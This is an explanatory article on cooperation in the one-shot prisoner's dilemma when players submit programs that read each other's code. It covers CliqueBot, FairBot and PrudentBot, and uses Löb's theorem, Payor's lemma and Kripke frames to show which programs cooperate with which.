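# Cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma: PrudentBot, timeless and updateless decision theory, and evolved cooperation under uncertainty

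## What is the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and what changes when each player can read the other's code?

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the one-shot version, they play once and never meet again. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, ran an experiment with a game of this kind in 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025), Albert Tucker then added the story, in which a prosecutor tempts two prisoners to confess against each other.

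In textbook game theory, rational players of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma defect. Philosophers, logicians and computer scientists have looked for ways to avoid this conclusion, mostly by letting each player reason about how the other decides. Evolutionary theorists, starting from the same payoff table, have asked how cooperation in single encounters could have evolved.

### The game and the case for defecting

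In each cell the first number is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | -1, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, -1 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists write T for the temptation to defect on a cooperator (3), R for the reward of mutual cooperation (2), P for the punishment of mutual defection (0) and S for the "sucker's payoff" of cooperating alone (-1). Any payoffs with T > R > P > S make a prisoner's dilemma. With these numbers, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3.

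If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets -1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Defection *strictly dominates* cooperation because it earns Row more whatever Column does, here by one point in each case. Row can work this out without knowing Column's payoffs or whether Column is rational.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, since a player who switches to cooperation drops from 0 to -1. It is the only one, because a cooperator can always gain by defecting, going from 2 to 3 if the other player cooperates and from -1 to 0 if the other player defects. In this equilibrium both players get 0, though each would get 2 if both cooperated.

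Repetition changes the calculation because a move now can affect what the other player does later. Against an opponent who cooperates until the first defection and defects ever after, steady cooperation earns an average total of 2/(1 - w), where w is the chance after each round that there will be another. Defecting at once earns 3 in the first round and nothing after that, so cooperation is at least as good whenever w is 1/3 or more. This result depends on the players not knowing which round is the last. If both know, they defect in that round because it is a one-shot game. Defecting in the round before then can't change what happens in the last one, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In a single play w is 0, so there is no later round in which to reward or punish anyone.

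### Playing against an exact copy

The dominance argument looks less secure if Column is an exact copy of Row, with the same dispositions and information, in a separate room. The copy will do whatever Row does. Two standard theories of rational choice imply opposite choices in this case.

*Causal decision theory* tells an agent to choose the act with the best expected causal consequences. Row's move has no causal effect on what happens in the other room, so the probability p that the copy cooperates is the same whichever move Row considers. Cooperating is worth 2p - (1 - p), or 3p - 1, and defecting is worth 3p. Defecting is therefore always worth 1 more, so the theory tells Row to defect.

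Under *evidential decision theory*, an agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility given that the agent performs it. Given that Row cooperates, the copy cooperates and Row gets 2. Given that Row defects, the copy defects and Row gets 0. Row should therefore cooperate. The copy need not be exact. Suppose the other player cooperates with probability q given that Row cooperates, and with probability r given that Row defects. Cooperating then has the higher expected utility when 3q - 1 exceeds 3r, that is, when q - r is more than 1/3. For example, Row should cooperate if q is 70% and r is 30%.

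A causal decision theorist will say that Row is mistaking evidence for a cause. Row's choice may indicate what the copy will do, but it doesn't affect the copy's move, so Row gives up a point by cooperating. The usual reply is that pairs of copies who reason this way get 0 each, while pairs who cooperate get 2 each.

The argument for cooperating is older than these labels. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, traces it to Anatol Rapoport in 1966 and compares the players to two good students who, given the same sum, must arrive at the same answer. Douglas Hofstadter later called this kind of reasoning "superrationality". Howard found the argument unusual and chose not to pursue the questions it raises about free will and backwards causation. He replaced the people with computer programs, which can check whether they are alike.

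### Players who submit programs

The idea of letting players inspect each other came from the economist Ken Binmore's 1987 paper *Modeling Rational Players*. He suggested that if the players are modeled as Turing machines, they can begin by exchanging their Gödel numbers, the integers that encode each machine's full description. Howard pictured this as the players wearing their Gödel numbers on their foreheads.

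Binmore did not think that this made cooperation in the dilemma rational. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) quotes a passage in which he mocks the player who assumes that everyone reasons as he does. Binmore likens this player to a bridge expert who usually loses and explains that he would have won if his opponents had played correctly. He held that rational play should include the ability to exploit bad play.

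A *program game* formalizes the set-up. Each player submits a program that takes the other program's source code as input and outputs a move. There are different ways to ensure that every program produces a move. Howard limited running time, while *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) allows for a rule that counts a program that never halts as defecting. The simplest programs ignore their input. *CooperateBot* always cooperates, and *DefectBot* always defects.

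Howard's contribution was a program that uses its input. He called it MIRROR, and learned just before printing that R. P. McAfee had reached the same result in an unpublished article of 1984. Barasz and colleagues call it *CliqueBot*, and the name has stuck. It works like this:

1. Read the opponent's source code.
2. Compare it, character by character, with CliqueBot's own source code.
3. If the two are identical, cooperate. Otherwise defect.

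Step 2 is difficult because a program that stored a complete copy of its own text would have to be longer than itself. Howard solves this by writing a set of instructions and then repeating them inside quotation marks. The program checks that the opponent's text begins with the quoted passage and that the rest is the same passage in quotation marks. Only a copy of the program passes both checks. Howard printed a version in 37 lines of BASIC.

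The following table gives the payoff to the program on the left when it meets the program at the top.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | -1 | -1 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **CliqueBot** | 3 | 0 | 2 |

CliqueBot never receives the payoff of -1. Barasz and colleagues call a program *unexploitable* if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. CliqueBot is unexploitable because it cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, and the copy runs the same comparison and cooperates too. DefectBot is trivially unexploitable, while CooperateBot is exploitable.

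Howard imagined a tournament with five copies of DefectBot and five of CliqueBot, in which everyone plays everyone else once. With the payoffs above, each DefectBot scores 0, and each CliqueBot scores 8, all of it from its four twins. (His own payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and 0, which gave totals of 9 and 13.)

Tennenholtz (2004) later formalized the concept in *Program Equilibrium*, observing that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. He defined a *program equilibrium* as a set of programs, one per player, such that no player gains by submitting a different one. It is a Nash equilibrium of the larger game in which players choose programs instead of moves.

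Two CliqueBots form such an equilibrium. If one player submits CliqueBot and the other submits any other program, the texts differ, so CliqueBot defects. The other program then earns -1 if it cooperates and 0 if it defects. Submitting CliqueBot would have earned 2, so neither player gains by switching.

Defecting is still the dominant move, because it scores one point more than cooperating whatever the other program outputs. But the other program's output can now depend on which program a player submits, so DefectBot is no longer the best submission against every opponent. Neither is CliqueBot, since against a program that cooperated only with the text of DefectBot, DefectBot would score 3 and CliqueBot 0. The best submission therefore depends on what the other player submits, whereas in the original game the best move never depended on the other player's move.

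### Cooperation becomes possible, and so does much else

CliqueBot's equilibrium is one of many. Economists have long known that when a game is repeated enough, equilibria can support any feasible payoffs that give each player at least the minimum the others can force on him, a result called a "folk theorem". *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) proves a counterpart for two-player games played once, replacing repetition with conditional commitments, such as submitted programs. For any finite two-player game, it constructs a set of commitment devices whose equilibria yield every payoff pair that the players could reach by a joint lottery over outcomes, provided that each gets at least his minimum. Each player can still play without any commitment.

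The construction extends CliqueBot's idea. Each player submits a description of a lottery, a random number and a fallback move. If the two descriptions match, the devices combine the random numbers and carry out the lottery. If they differ, each device plays its fallback, which the players have chosen to hold each other to the minimum payoff. Tennenholtz had proved a narrower theorem in which the players randomise independently. The two theorems cover the same payoffs in a dilemma with the payoffs used here, because cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3. They can differ in other games. In one example that Kalai and colleagues work through, the best equal payoff rises from 3⅛ with independent randomisation to 5 with a joint lottery.

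In the dilemma, the minimum is 0, because either player can keep the other from getting more than that by defecting. The theorem therefore covers payoffs of 2 each and 0 each. It also covers a lopsided arrangement in which Column always cooperates and Row cooperates with probability 1/3. Row then averages 2⅔ and Column averages 0, but Column still can't gain by submitting a different program.

Mutual defection is also still an equilibrium. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a pair of fixed moves is an equilibrium in the original game, then programs that always make those moves are an equilibrium in the game with readable code. If one player submits DefectBot, the other can't earn more than 0 with any program, so DefectBot against DefectBot is stable. Reading code therefore makes cooperation possible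 but doesn't ensure that the players reach it. Kalai and colleagues compare the players to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of contracts, where a sale goes through only if both happen to sign the same one. The players could probably solve this problem by talking beforehand, but the game doesn't include that step.

### Why comparing text is a poor way to cooperate

CliqueBot makes this coordination problem about as hard as it could be, because the players must agree on every character. Howard noted that inserting a few extra spaces in one line, and adjusting the stored copy to match, produces a second self-recognising program that defects against the first. Two players who have the same idea but type it differently therefore get 0 each. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues conclude in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that CliqueBots need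 prior coordination beyond the exchange of source code, which makes the result much less interesting.

A program could carry a list of acceptable opponents, but its author would have to foresee each of them. Howard suggested comparing only the subroutine that each program uses for the dilemma, so that otherwise different programs could still recognise one another. The economist Nakayama generalised Howard's program to one that also recognises similar programs. These changes let more programs cooperate with one another, but somebody still has to specify in advance which differences matter.

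It would be better to base the move on what the opponent does. The obvious method is to simulate the opponent's program running on one's own code, then play the same move. This works well against CooperateBot and DefectBot, but it fails when two such programs meet. To find its move, program A must run B on A's code, which requires running A on B's code, which requires running B on A's code again. The simulations never end, so neither program produces a move. A time limit stops the regress only by forcing a default move, which may as well be defection.

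Kalai and colleagues identify a problem that underlies the regress. If each player commits to matching the other's *move*, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy the commitments. If one commits to matching and the other to mismatching, no pair of moves satisfies both. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by having each device respond to the other device rather than to its move, and CliqueBot does the same by comparing texts. A program that responds to its opponent's behaviour needs another way to reach a definite answer. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes programs that simulate their opponent but sometimes cooperate without doing so, which allows the simulation to end. A program called FairBot doesn't run its opponent but searches for a proof that the opponent cooperates.

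### Three different questions

Arguments about the one-shot dilemma can easily confuse three questions. The first is which program to submit. Causal decision theory allows cooperation here because a player's code causally affects what the other program outputs, so a causal decision theorist who expects to face CliqueBot will submit CliqueBot. The second is which act is rational for someone who is already facing a copy and has nothing left to submit. Causal and evidential decision theory still disagree about this. The third is which behaviour evolves. Howard argued that a small group of invaders would do badly in a population of self-recognising programs and die out, which is a claim about what persists once it is common. This could be true even if no member of the population had a good reason to cooperate, and having such a reason would not show that cooperators spread.

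## How can a program cooperate by proving that its opponent cooperates?

A proof can show what a program will do without anyone running it. For example, we can prove that a program that doubles its input never outputs an odd number, and the proof covers every input. FairBot uses proofs to avoid the endless chain of simulations. To search for a proof about its opponent, it needs a formal language for stating facts about programs and fixed rules for proving them.

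### Turning statements about programs into statements about numbers

The usual choice is *Peano Arithmetic* (PA), a standard theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its axioms describe addition and multiplication and include induction: if 0 has some property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. A proof in PA is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic, so a computer can check it.

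PA's formulas are only about numbers, but Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 how numbers can encode other things. Source code is a string of characters, so a number can encode it. Another number can encode a record of every step in a program's run. The claim "X cooperates when given Y's code" becomes "some number encodes a complete run of X on Y's code that ends in cooperation". Checking whether a particular number encodes such a run takes only arithmetic.

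Numbers can encode proofs too. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) distinguishes two claims that are easy to confuse. "PA ⊢ φ" is a claim about PA, made from outside it, that some PA proof ends in the sentence φ. "□φ", read "box φ", is a sentence of arithmetic that is true if some number encodes a PA proof of φ. □φ is in PA's own language, so it can be a line in a PA proof. PA can therefore prove facts about programs that search for PA proofs.

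The box obeys three rules:

- **Necessitation:** if PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ. The proof of φ is a finite object, and PA can verify each of its lines.
- **Distributivity:** PA proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Joining a proof of "if φ then ψ" to a proof of φ gives a proof of ψ.
- **Internal necessitation:** PA proves □φ → □□φ. This is the necessitation rule stated as a theorem inside PA.

PA can't prove every sentence of the form □φ → φ, though mathematicians normally accept them all because they take PA to be *sound*, meaning that everything it proves is true.

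### FairBot

Barasz and colleagues define FairBot as follows, with X standing for the opponent:

```
FairBot(X):
    if PA proves "X cooperates with FairBot":
        cooperate
    else:
        defect
```

The definition mentions FairBot's own code, which the program can obtain by the same quotation trick that CliqueBot uses. The search has no limit, so a literal implementation would never stop if there were no proof. Barasz and colleagues avoid this by treating their programs as formulas of arithmetic, so that FairBot cooperates if a proof exists and defects if none does. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) deals with programs that have to stop searching.

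FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot because PA easily proves that a program that always cooperates will cooperate. No such proof exists for DefectBot, so FairBot defects against it.

No program can exploit FairBot if PA is sound. If FairBot cooperates with a program X, then PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, and since PA proves only truths, X does cooperate. FairBot therefore never gets the payoff of -1. This holds for any X, even one written specifically to trick FairBot.

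It also means that no program can earn more than 2 against FairBot, because earning 3 would require defecting while FairBot cooperated, which can't happen. Duclaux and colleagues first establish that two such programs cooperate with each other, which is not obvious, and then use this limit to show that the pair is a program equilibrium.

### FairBot against itself

FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself if and only if PA proves that it does. If there is a proof, both copies find it and cooperate, so the sentence proved is true. If there is no proof, both copies defect, which also fits the definition. The code seems to allow either outcome, much as "this sentence is true" could be true or false without contradiction.

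Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other, even though a proof that one cooperates would apparently have to show that it finds a proof that the other cooperates, and so on. Duclaux and colleagues note that someone who reasons this way would expect mutual defection, since no finite proof can contain an infinite regress.

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether PA proves a sentence that asserts its own provability in PA. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) points out that "FairBot cooperates with FairBot" is such a sentence. In 1955 Martin Löb published a proof that PA does prove such sentences, and his argument gives a more general result.

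**Löb's theorem.** If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

By Löb's theorem, PA can prove "if PA proves Q, then Q" only if it can also prove Q. For instance, PA can't prove "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" unless it also proves the conjecture. This is unusual, because a proof of "if P then Q" is normally no reason to believe Q. Levine mentions a famous special case, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. When Q is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, the conditional amounts to the claim that PA is consistent, so if PA proves its own consistency, it also proves 0 = 1.

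The proof of Löb's theorem uses an auxiliary sentence L, which is equivalent in PA to "if L is provable, then φ", or □L → φ. Gödel's methods guarantee that such a sentence exists for every φ. Assume that PA proves □φ → φ. PA can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose that L is provable. Since L is equivalent to □L → φ, the sentence □L → φ is provable too.
2. By internal necessitation, □L is also provable.
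3. Joining these two proofs gives a proof of φ. So □L → □φ.
4. By assumption, □φ → φ. So □L → φ.
5. But □L → φ is equivalent to L, so PA has now proved L.
6. By necessitation PA proves □L, and together with step 4 this gives φ.

Löb's theorem shows that FairBot cooperates with itself. Let φ be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". PA can prove from FairBot's code that if φ has a proof, FairBot finds it and cooperates. In symbols, PA proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, PA proves φ. Both copies find this proof and cooperate, so each gets a payoff of 2.

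Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev, who proved it in an unpublished draft called *Self-referential algorithms for cooperation in one-shot games*. They reproduce his proof with his permission.

### Two programs that are not copies

The short proof uses a single sentence φ to describe both moves, so it depends on the two players being the same program. If cooperation required identical programs, FairBot would be little better than CliqueBot. Barasz and colleagues therefore give a second proof, which treats the players as separate programs, FairBot₁ and FairBot₂. Let A be "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and let B be "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁".

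| | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □A → B | FairBot₂ cooperates if it finds a proof that FairBot₁ does |
| 2 | □B → A | FairBot₁ cooperates if it finds a proof that FairBot₂ does |
| 3 | (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B) | Lines 1 and 2 together |
| 4 | □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B) | A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each |
| 5 | □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B) | Lines 4 and 3 together |
| 6 | A ∧ B | Löb's theorem, applied to line 5 |

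Only lines 1 and 2 use the programs' code, and they require only that each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other cooperates. The programs can differ in their variable names, spacing, programming language and even how they encode formulas as numbers.

LaVictoire and colleagues present this as cooperation at equilibrium without the prior coordination that CliqueBots need. The outcome still depends on what each player submits. A FairBot that meets a DefectBot gets 0, but a DefectBot in its place would also get 0.

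The programs don't have to search for proofs in the same formal system, either. According to Barasz and colleagues, it is enough that both programs' systems can prove every theorem of a common core, a system in which Löb's theorem holds and which can prove lines 1 and 2. The common core then proves A ∧ B, so both programs' systems do too.

In an extreme example, one FairBot uses PA+1, which is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, and the other uses PA with the added axiom that PA is *inconsistent*. The two systems contradict each other, but both contain all of PA. PA proves that the two programs cooperate, so both programs find a proof and cooperate.

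A program that uses a false theory can cooperate with other FairBots, but it may be exploitable, as the second of these FairBots is. By Gödel's theorem its system is consistent if PA is, but its extra axiom is false, so the argument from soundness fails. An opponent might, for example, cooperate only if it finds a contradiction in PA. The FairBot's system proves that the opponent will find one, so the FairBot cooperates. The opponent finds none and defects.

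### Why they cooperate instead of defecting

Barasz and colleagues attribute FairBot's cooperation to the "positive criterion for action" in its code. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise defects. A proof of defection has no effect on it. PA can therefore use FairBot's code to prove "if cooperation is provable, then FairBot cooperates", but the code provides no similar proof of "if defection is provable, then FairBot defects". Löb's theorem needs a conditional of this kind, and only the one about cooperation is available. The proof doesn't use the payoffs, and Löb's theorem doesn't favour cooperation in general.

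Duclaux and colleagues discuss CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", which swaps the two moves in FairBot's rule. In its unlimited form, it defects if PA proves that its opponent defects against it, and otherwise cooperates. Let φ now be "CupodBot defects against CupodBot". If φ has a proof, CupodBot finds it and defects, so PA proves □φ → φ. Löb's theorem then gives φ, and both copies defect. Two CupodBots therefore get 0 each, while two FairBots get 2 each, even though CupodBot is the program that cooperates by default.

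This makes it harder to read the FairBot result as a vindication of the old argument that similar reasoners should cooperate. That argument compares the payoffs of mutual cooperation and mutual defection. FairBot's programmer made that comparison when choosing which move should require a proof, but FairBot itself does not make it.

### A shorter route: Payor's lemma

James Payor found a result that can replace Löb's theorem in proofs of this kind. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2023) uses it to prove that the members of a group cooperate.

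**Payor's lemma.** If PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.

Let x be "everyone in the group cooperates". In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023), Critch reads □x → x as a statement that the group is trustworthy: if there is a proof that everyone will cooperate, then everyone will. The lemma's assumption is that the group cooperates whenever there is a proof of its trustworthiness. The whole proof takes six steps:

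1. x → (□x → x). This is a tautology: if x is true, then "if □x, then x" is true as well.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from step 1 by necessitation and distributivity.
3. □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. □x → x, from steps 2 and 3. The group is trustworthy.
5. □(□x → x), from step 4 by necessitation. There is a proof that the group is trustworthy.
6. x, from steps 5 and 3. Everyone cooperates.

To use the lemma, each member runs a program that cooperates if it can prove that the group is trustworthy in this sense. Critch works through the case of three members, who may use different extensions of PA. He counts about 6 lines of logic in this proof, compared with about 18 in one that uses Löb's theorem. The 18 lines include a proof of Löb's theorem, so the difference is much smaller for anyone who already accepts the theorem.

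A more lasting advantage is that Payor's lemma requires fewer assumptions than Löb's theorem. Its proof uses neither an auxiliary sentence like L nor internal necessitation. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* points out that the lemma therefore holds in every *normal* modal logic, the broad family of logics with the rules of necessitation and distributivity. Löb's theorem fails in some theories that assign probabilities to their own statements, so Payor's lemma interests people who want programs to cooperate without certainty.

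For two players, the lemma suggests a different-looking FairBot. Write P for "this program cooperates" and Q for "the opponent cooperates". The original FairBot satisfies P ↔ □Q. The new one satisfies P ↔ □(□P → Q), so it cooperates if it can prove that Q is true whenever P is provable. This seems closer to asking how the opponent would respond.

But "if □P, then Q" is automatically true whenever □P is false. One reader of Critch's post worried that a program like this might prove that no proof of its own cooperation exists, and then cooperate for no good reason. Payor replied that it can never prove this. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so a proof that some sentence is unprovable would also prove that PA is consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

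### Several definitions of one program

The new FairBot turns out to make the same moves as the old one. A short argument in the comments on Critch's post shows why:

- If □Q, then □(□P → Q), because a proof of Q is also enough to prove "if □P, then Q". So □Q → P.
- P is equivalent to a sentence that begins with a box, so internal necessitation gives P → □P, and then P → □□P. But P also implies □(□P → Q), which by distributivity gives □□P → □Q. So P → □Q.

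Together these give P ↔ □Q, the original definition, so the new program is unexploitable for the same reason as before. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* argued in March 2026 that the Payor version was more promising because proofs about it were easier to follow. Its sequel, published in July, is titled *My "Payorian FairBot" was just the original FairBot*.

*Is there only one FairBot* reaches the same conclusion by another method and adds a third definition, which Slepnev had posted online. It relies on a theorem that Barasz and colleagues also use. If an equation for a sentence P has P on its right-hand side only inside boxes, then any two sentences that satisfy the equation are provably equivalent. Two definitions therefore agree if substituting □Q for P in the new one gives a theorem.

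The same theorem resolves the puzzle about self-play, where the equation is P ↔ □P. The sentence 0 = 0 satisfies it, because PA proves both 0 = 0 and □(0 = 0). Any other solution must be equivalent to 0 = 0, and therefore provable. Mutual defection is not a second solution, because 0 = 1 would satisfy the equation only if PA proved its own consistency.

The post also asks whether FairBot is the only program that is unexploitable, cooperates with itself, and looks only at how its opponent plays against it. A commenter gave a counterexample, P ↔ □□Q, which cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that the opponent cooperates. It cooperates with itself by Löb's theorem, and applying soundness twice shows that it is unexploitable. But it is not equivalent to FairBot, and a stricter program called PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot but defects against the commenter's program.

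### What FairBot gives away

FairBot's payoffs against the programs introduced so far are:

| Opponent | FairBot's move | Opponent's move | FairBot's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | 2 |
| DefectBot | Defect | Defect | 0 |
| CliqueBot | Defect | Defect | 0 |
| FairBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | 2 |

The match against CooperateBot is the only one in which FairBot could have done better by changing its move alone, given how the opponent's code responds. Defecting would have earned 3 points instead of 2, because CooperateBot cooperates with everyone, even DefectBot. FairBot misses the extra point because it checks whether its opponent cooperates, but not whether that cooperation depends on anything.

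## What does PrudentBot add, and is it the best such program?

PrudentBot scores one point more than FairBot against CooperateBot, because it defects where FairBot cooperates. Barasz and colleagues built it by adding a second test to FairBot's rule. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the second test because it cooperates with every opponent.

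```
PrudentBot(X):
    if PA proves "X cooperates with PrudentBot"
       and PA+1 proves "X defects against DefectBot":
        cooperate
    else:
        defect
```

PrudentBot is unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot, because the second test can only turn cooperation into defection. Two PrudentBots earn 2 each and form a program equilibrium, as two FairBots do.

### Why the second test needs a stronger system

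The second test uses PA+1, which takes the consistency of PA as an axiom. PrudentBot needs this stronger system when it meets a copy of itself, because it then needs a proof that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot.

This looks obvious from outside PA, since PA doesn't prove that DefectBot cooperates. But PA can't prove that it lacks such a proof, because that would also prove its own consistency. PA+1 can, because it assumes that PA is consistent. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so if PA is consistent, it can't also prove that DefectBot cooperates.

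The same difficulty arises whenever a program defects because its search for a proof has failed. PA can confirm that a search succeeds by checking the proof, but it can't prove that a search fails. FairBot never needs to prove this, but PrudentBot does, because many of the programs worth cooperating with defect against DefectBot only after a failed search.

### Modal agents and their rank

FairBot and PrudentBot belong to a family that Barasz and colleagues call *modal agents*. The move of a modal agent depends only on what is provable about its opponent's moves, either against the agent itself or against simpler modal agents. Writing X(Y) for "X cooperates with Y" and ⊥ for a contradiction such as 0 = 1, the two programs are:

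- **FairBot:** FB(X) ↔ □X(FB)
- **PrudentBot:** PB(X) ↔ □X(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DB))

The sentence ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent. Proving something in PA+1 is the same as proving in PA that it holds if PA is consistent, which is why the second half of PrudentBot's formula includes ¬□⊥ as a condition. In a modal agent's formula, every mention of the opponent's move must be inside a box, so a rule such as "cooperate if X cooperates", which has no box, would not define a modal agent.

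The *rank* of a modal agent counts layers of reference to other programs. An agent of rank 0 considers only how its opponent plays against the agent itself. CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot have rank 0. PrudentBot also considers how its opponent plays against DefectBot, so it has rank 1. An agent of rank 2 may refer to agents of rank 0 and 1, and so on. This ordering prevents two agents from being defined in terms of each other.

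Modal agents treat two opponents alike if PA proves that those opponents make the same move against everyone. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it defects against a reformatted copy of itself.

### Working out a match world by world

We can work out how two modal agents play without searching for proofs, using a method named after the logician Saul Kripke. It uses a table that lists whether each statement is true or false at "worlds" numbered 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The rule is that □φ is true at a world if φ is true at every lower world.

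World 0 has no lower worlds, so every boxed sentence is true there, including □⊥. It represents the case in which PA is inconsistent and proves everything. From world 1 on, □⊥ is false because ⊥ is false at world 0. PA proves a sentence about a match between modal agents if the sentence is true at every world, and PA+1 proves it if it is true from world 1 on. An agent's actual move is the one it makes at all sufficiently high-numbered worlds.

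The forum post *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* shows that a value always persists. Once φ is false at some world, □φ is false at every higher world, so a boxed sentence can change value only once, from true to false. A modal agent's formula combines finitely many boxed sentences, so its value can change only finitely many times.

The simplest match for PrudentBot is against **DefectBot**. PrudentBot first tests whether PA proves that DefectBot cooperates. That statement is true at world 0 and false from world 1 onward, so PrudentBot cooperates only at world 0, and its actual move is to defect.

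CooperateBot passes the first test at every world. The second test is the boxed form of "if PA is consistent, CooperateBot defects against DefectBot". The conditional itself is true at world 0, where PA counts as inconsistent, and false from world 1 onward, because CooperateBot never defects. The boxed form is therefore true at worlds 0 and 1 and false from world 2 onward, so PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot.

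**FairBot** cooperates with DefectBot at world 0 and defects from world 1 onward. The statement "If PA is consistent, FairBot defects against DefectBot" is therefore true at every world, so FairBot always passes the second test. Only the first test remains, and there each program's move depends on the other's moves at lower worlds. Both cooperate at world 0, so both cooperate at world 1 and, by the same reasoning, at every higher world.

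Like FairBot, a copy of PrudentBot cooperates with DefectBot only at world 0, so it passes the second test, and the two copies cooperate at every world.

| PrudentBot's opponent | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Actual move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | C | D | D | D | Defect |
| CooperateBot | C | C | D | D | Defect |
| FairBot | C | C | C | C | Cooperate |
| PrudentBot | C | C | C | C | Cooperate |

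If the second test uses PA instead, the phrase "if PA is consistent" disappears, and the test becomes a box around "the opponent defects against DefectBot". The altered program still cooperates with DefectBot at world 0, so when it plays a copy of itself, this sentence is false at world 0 and the boxed version is false from world 1 on. The two copies therefore defect against each other. The altered program and FairBot also end up defecting against each other, because FairBot also cooperates with DefectBot at world 0.

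The method is easy to automate, and two of the researchers, Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff, wrote a program that does it. Until they had the program, the researchers found nothing better than a candidate called Masquerade, according to Patrick LaVictoire's forum post announcing the work. Masquerade met almost all of their requirements but didn't cooperate with the original FairBot.

### How the four programs compare

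The table gives the payoff to the program on the left when it meets the program at the top.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | -1 | 2 | -1 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as the other three programs against each of these opponents. It dominates FairBot in this table but not in general, contrary to Arbital's online explainer *Modal combat*. Against the commenter's variant of FairBot, which cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates, FairBot earns 2 and PrudentBot earns 0. The variant's move against DefectBot is "cooperate" at worlds 0 and 1 and "defect" only from world 2, so PA+1 can't prove that it defects, and the variant fails PrudentBot's second test.

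Running the second test in a stronger system solves this problem. PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, PA+3 adds the axiom that PA+2 is consistent, and so on. A PrudentBot that uses PA+2 for its second test cooperates with the program just described. Barasz and colleagues note that using a much higher system lets PrudentBot cooperate with more programs without making it less safe, since its safety depends only on the first test.

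Strengthening both tests together is a mistake. LaVictoire worked out that two PrudentBots cooperate if and only if each one's second system can prove the consistency of the other's first system. A PrudentBot that uses PA and PA+1 therefore doesn't cooperate with one that uses PA+1 and PA+2, because PA+1 can't prove its own consistency. He said he would submit a version that uses PA for the first test and PA+N for the second, with some large N. With N = 100, it cooperates with the original PrudentBot and even with one that uses PA+99 and PA+1000.

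### Could a program manage without DefectBot?

PrudentBot needs to refer to DefectBot or some other program, although the reference looks awkward. Barasz and colleagues prove that no modal agent of rank 0, meaning one that considers only how its opponent plays against the agent itself, both achieves mutual cooperation with FairBot and defects against CooperateBot.

Suppose that a rank-0 agent X achieves mutual cooperation with FairBot. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that X cooperates with it, so PA must prove this. PA can check the proof, so it also proves that FairBot will find it and cooperate with X. PA also proves that CooperateBot cooperates with X. X considers only what is provable about its opponent's move against X, and this is the same for FairBot and CooperateBot, so X must cooperate with CooperateBot as well.

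Readers of the announcement proposed two rank-0 rivals to PrudentBot. One of them, ADTBot, cooperates if it can prove that its cooperation would bring about the opponent's, and can't prove that the opponent would cooperate even if ADTBot defected. It defects against CooperateBot, so the theorem implies that it and FairBot can't cooperate with each other. Its proposer blamed FairBot for defecting because of what ADTBot would do if FairBot's proof system were inconsistent. An inconsistent FairBot would cooperate with everyone, so defecting against it would be the right move. FairBot can't prove that its own system is consistent, so it can't prove that ADTBot will cooperate.

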